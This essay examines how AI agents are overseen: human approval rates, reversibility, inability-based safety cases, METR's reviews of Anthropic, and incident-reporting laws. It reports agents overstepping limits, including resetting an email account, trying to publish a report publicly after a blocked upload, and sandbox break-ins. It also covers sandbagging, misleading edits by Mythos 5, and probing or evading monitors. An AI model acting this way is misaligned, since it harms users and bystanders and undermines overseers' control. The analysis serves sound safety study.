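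Repeated runs help with random errors but not with a mistake that the agent makes on most runs. An agent that relies on an outdated inventory will reach the same wrong conclusion each time, and its overseer may become more confident because the runs agree. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using redundant agents to check each other's outputs, but even models from different companies often miss the same errors.

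Repeating a task can add to the harm if every run acts on the real world. If one run has a 2% chance of deleting the only copy of a file, five independent runs have a 9.6% chance of deleting it. If five runs each pay the same invoice, four of the payments are duplicates. Each run should therefore work on a draft or a copy.

### Reversibility and permissions

L, the loss in the review rule, is smaller when someone can undo the action. Suppose the $10,000 failure is the deletion of some records, and a backup lets staff restore them for $600. A $1,000 review is then not worthwhile even if the agent is certain to delete them. Backups, drafts and delays before payment can therefore replace many reviews, as long as the agent can't delete the backup or skip the delay.

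Basing permissions on reversibility would also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions would ask about eight times. However, Claude itself judged which actions were irreversible, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where saved versions make it easy to undo work. An agent that answers customers' emails would ask far more often.

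Users may also overlook harm to other people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. Its user would probably have considered booking a class low-risk.

Permissions can also depend on the type of action. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking for approval. A user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a shell command (an instruction typed directly to the computer) can last for a whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks for approval again.

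Reading a file changes nothing, but it can expose a password to a stranger, and the exposure can't be undone. Steps that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, such as reading a customer list and then publishing a report that contains it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

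Approval also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher sent an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher, who didn't own the account, approved this twice, and the agent reset the account and lost access to its mail.

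A refusal may not stop an agent, since agents tend to look for another way to finish the task. At Anthropic, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public website. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. IMDA recommends that software refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This default is safest when waiting does no harm, but an urgent security repair may need a different rule.

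### How well people review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Automation bias is a tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Both make it risky to assume that an action is safe because a person approved it.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test. A research company hired 1,053 testers to work on a coding task with the agent. The testers knew they were being studied but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check.

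| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and an engineer working on a company's live database might review commands more carefully than testers who had no projects of their own to protect.

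Fatigue explains only part of why testers missed dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource and contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. Reducing the number of requests should help, but these testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

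Approval may fail partly because some requests don't show users what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script contains. People report failures much more often than uneventful sessions, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails.

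In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience with risk doesn't seem to make people more careful. Developers who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven kinds of action. The answers were self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

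Usage records show that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

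Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32% of interruptions), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The data don't show how often an interruption prevented harm. On Anthropic's service for other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

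Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require human approval for every action, though it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its test results support its conclusion. IMDA and the six cyber security agencies don't ask for approval of every action either, but they recommend it for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. The cyber security agencies are stricter about where to use agents, and advise organisations to give them only low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information.

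People may oversee agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. These rates don't directly measure how careful users were, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, and a plan gives people more to disagree with. IMDA suggests tracking how often and how quickly reviewers overrule an agent, but a low rate could mean careless reviewers or a good agent. A company could distinguish the two by planting fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

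### The dispute over accident-style oversight

Rabanser and colleagues want to oversee agents much as engineers oversee aircraft and nuclear reactors. The US aviation regulator's target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an agent meet minimum scores for consistency and safety before it leaves a pilot project, and stricter requirements as it gains autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work. They also report harm separately from their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a catastrophe on one task in a hundred.

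Measured failure rates give an operator a better value of p for the review rule than the agent's own estimate does, and limits on the severity of failures reduce L. An operator can use both without determining what the agent is aiming at.

Critics answer that a system that consistently pursues a wrong aim could pass such tests. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's, and their study does not cover alignment. The six agencies also warn that agents may act differently during evaluations.

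Unlike a system with random faults, one with a wrong aim might also search for gaps in safeguards. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of dangerous commands. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, an agent would have a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 69% chance in ten. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. This limits the number of attempts but leaves the next decision to a person, and the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands.

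Accident analysis involves more than counting errors, though. The six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts look for dangerous interactions between the parts of a system as well as for parts that break. Analysts don't need to know whether an agent would send a harmful command by mistake or on purpose to study what would happen if it did. The critics' objection is therefore stronger against error rates than against accident analysis in general. But if an agent is working around safeguards, analysts who assume the safeguards fail at random would underestimate the danger.

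Many measures would help whether an agent is honestly mistaken or ignores warning signs. Before the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable and monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may turn out to be false. In Anthropic's own tests, software blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Narrow permissions, protected backups and logs that the agent can't edit also help in both cases.

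The two approaches need the same limited computing and skilled people. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. Researchers looking for a wrong aim may learn more from a few unusual situations, or from replaying one suspicious run many times with different evidence, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. Fixed tests make it easier to compare agents over time, but an agent is more likely to recognise them as tests.

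Human reviewers have limited time. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of those warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. More automated alerts would not have solved this unless reviewers also had more time to investigate them.

How an operator divides effort between measuring error rates and looking for wrong aims should depend on what the agent can do. If the agent only drafts reports that a competent person checks, error rates cover most of what matters. If it can run commands across a hospital's network, more of the effort should go to looking for wrong aims, because a low error rate doesn't rule out a rare and deliberate harmful act.

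## Safety claims that rest on an agent's limits

A developer may argue that its agent is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument. It has three steps:

1. A catastrophe of a certain kind requires certain abilities, such as running a long operation without anyone noticing.
2. Tests show that the agent lacks at least one of these abilities.
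3. The risk of that catastrophe is therefore low.

A safety argument based on an agent's limits is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's aims. Nobody checks a chess program for hidden motives, because it can only play chess.

### How each step can fail

The first step requires a full list of the ways a catastrophe could happen, including blunders like the hospital shutdown, which take far less ability than a plan carried out against resistance. The overall risk is

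q × a + (1 − q) × b,

where q is the chance that the agent has the abilities a plan requires, a is the chance of a catastrophe if it has them, and b is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose q is 5%, a is 2% and b is 0.1%. The total is then about 0.2%, and almost half of it comes from the case in which the agent lacks the abilities. Better tests that cut q to 1% would still leave a risk of about 0.12%, because they do nothing about b.

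In the second step, tests can miss an ability that the agent has. If an agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it will fail all ten attempts in a test, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts during ordinary use. An agent might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Tests can also become too easy to show what an agent can't do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic,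 which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Opinions are weaker evidence than hard tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. Some of that evidence came only after the model's release, when a mistaken claim could already have done harm.

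The third step assumes that the agent people use is no more capable than the one that testers evaluated. But tools and larger budgets can add abilities, and they explain part of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. Agents can also gain abilities by working in teams, as when thousands of them found the Navier–Stokes proof. A claim about one agent given an hour of computing therefore doesn't cover a thousand copies given a week.

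### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic relies on more than its models' inability to do harm. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that there is very unlikely to be severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

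In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed with the "low" rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

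If METR is right, Anthropic's safety case depends mostly on what its models are unable to do, and the other claims couldn't yet support the case without that inability if the models became much more capable. METR's review was fairly brief. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but it required no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Other METR work gives reasons to doubt the remaining layers. In March, METR (2026) warned that Anthropic's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 might be less informative because models can notice that they are being tested. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in which testers found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

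### How long a claim lasts

An inability claim can become false when a company trains a better model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

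The main measurement was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes are additive, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

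Suppose a company's best agent would take m months to reach a dangerous level at the old rate of progress. If progress is now s times as fast, that margin lasts m/s months. A six-month margin lasts three months at double speed, and between two and 4.6 months across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for s. Writing and reviewing the safety claim uses up some of that time. Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July and came out 30 days later. METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days after the cutoff, when a three-month margin would already have run out.

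This calculation applies to a company's newest models. A model already on sale changes less, although better tools can still make it more capable. Benchmark scores may also be weak evidence of the abilities a catastrophe requires. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier, more realistic half of an earlier set of METR tasks. Those models are now old, but the gap between tidy tests and real work could make a margin last longer than the scores suggest.

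Anthropic's claim about research automation changed within months. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

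On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The August claim may therefore have been correct when Anthropic made it, but it was out of date within three months.

### The case for gradual progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish improvements in models from three other stages: building products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners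 had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm have good reason to adopt AI slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system's power matters more than its intelligence. People decide how much access an AI gets, and they can restrict, monitor and audit it. A system that badly misreads its instructions should fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. On this view, a claim that an agent is safe can still hold after the agent gains skills it lacked, because it still needs access that institutions grant slowly.

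METR's estimate is consistent with the gradual view because it measures progress in methods, not adoption, and slow experiments still delay research however fast agents think. The café and the shop that agents run at a loss also fit this view.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, and that AI research could speed up inside a few companies before the wider economy changes. METR's findings support the second claim, since AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The break-ins of 2026 also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because those models reached the internet through a configuration error, without anyone deciding to trust them with access.

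The two sides have since written a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology, and that transparency, auditing and reporting are worthwhile whichever forecast is right.

### Expiry dates and re-testing

A developer could give each inability claim an expiry date, set well before the estimated margin runs out, and end the claim earlier if it trains a stronger model or gives agents new tools or access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a condition of this kind in Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which also applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a condition works only if someone checks each new model against it, whereas an expiry date ends the claim even if nobody does.

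Testing a model only at its release can come too late, because companies use their models internally first. METR (2026) argues in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for risks from misalignment. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered four weeks of agents' use inside the companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, which is about as long as a six-month margin would last if AI progress doubled in speed.

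Nobody knows exactly how to set the date. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even for the coming months. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on them.

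### Assessors inside laboratories

Outside experts can notice sooner that a safety claim no longer holds if they work inside the company. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish about risk, but it can require redactions.

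Outside scrutiny has already helped uncover one failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth break-in, which its July review had missed, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's oversight of Anthropic can't do what a bank regulator does. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are real weaknesses, but they haven't kept METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions, including criticism of how Anthropic described the speed of its own research.

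Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Assessors could give regulators the full evidence without publishing it, but the regulators would need staff able to evaluate it.

### What reporting laws would bring to light

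SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, and it applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law covers four kinds of incident:

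- Someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, for example when a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and causes more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

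New York's definition, as amended, closely follows California's. Both laws should therefore reveal the worst outcomes and some serious deception that hasn't yet hurt anyone, but they wouldn't reveal most of the errors that experiments and business trials have found. When an agent overrates its work, pays an old bank account, exceeds its budget or breaks a colleague's code, the error is reportable only if the result is extreme.

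A fatal mistake might not count either. If an agent relied on an outdated inventory and shut down an intensive care machine, its developer would have to decide whether that was a loss of control, a term California's law doesn't define. The developer has the duty to report, but the hospital would probably learn of the death first.

Even the four break-ins probably fall outside the definition. They caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to avoid its oversight. In the British incident, Mythos 5 edited its messages to mislead members of the public, not its developer. The public knows about these cases largely because Anthropic and AISI chose to disclose them. The Minab strike would probably be exempt whatever role AI played, because California excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

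The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline matters less than how quickly someone notices the problem. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. A deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened that seven-month gap. The reports go to state officials, so the public may see only anonymised summaries.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, calls for stricter reporting of incidents and near misses. Depending on how lawmakers defined a near miss, such a rule could cover the break-ins and give assessors examples of failures before anyone dies. It would also produce many more reports, so regulators would need a way to tell a spam message from an attempted attack.

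Federal law could instead weaken the state rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, though it also contained some stronger provisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.
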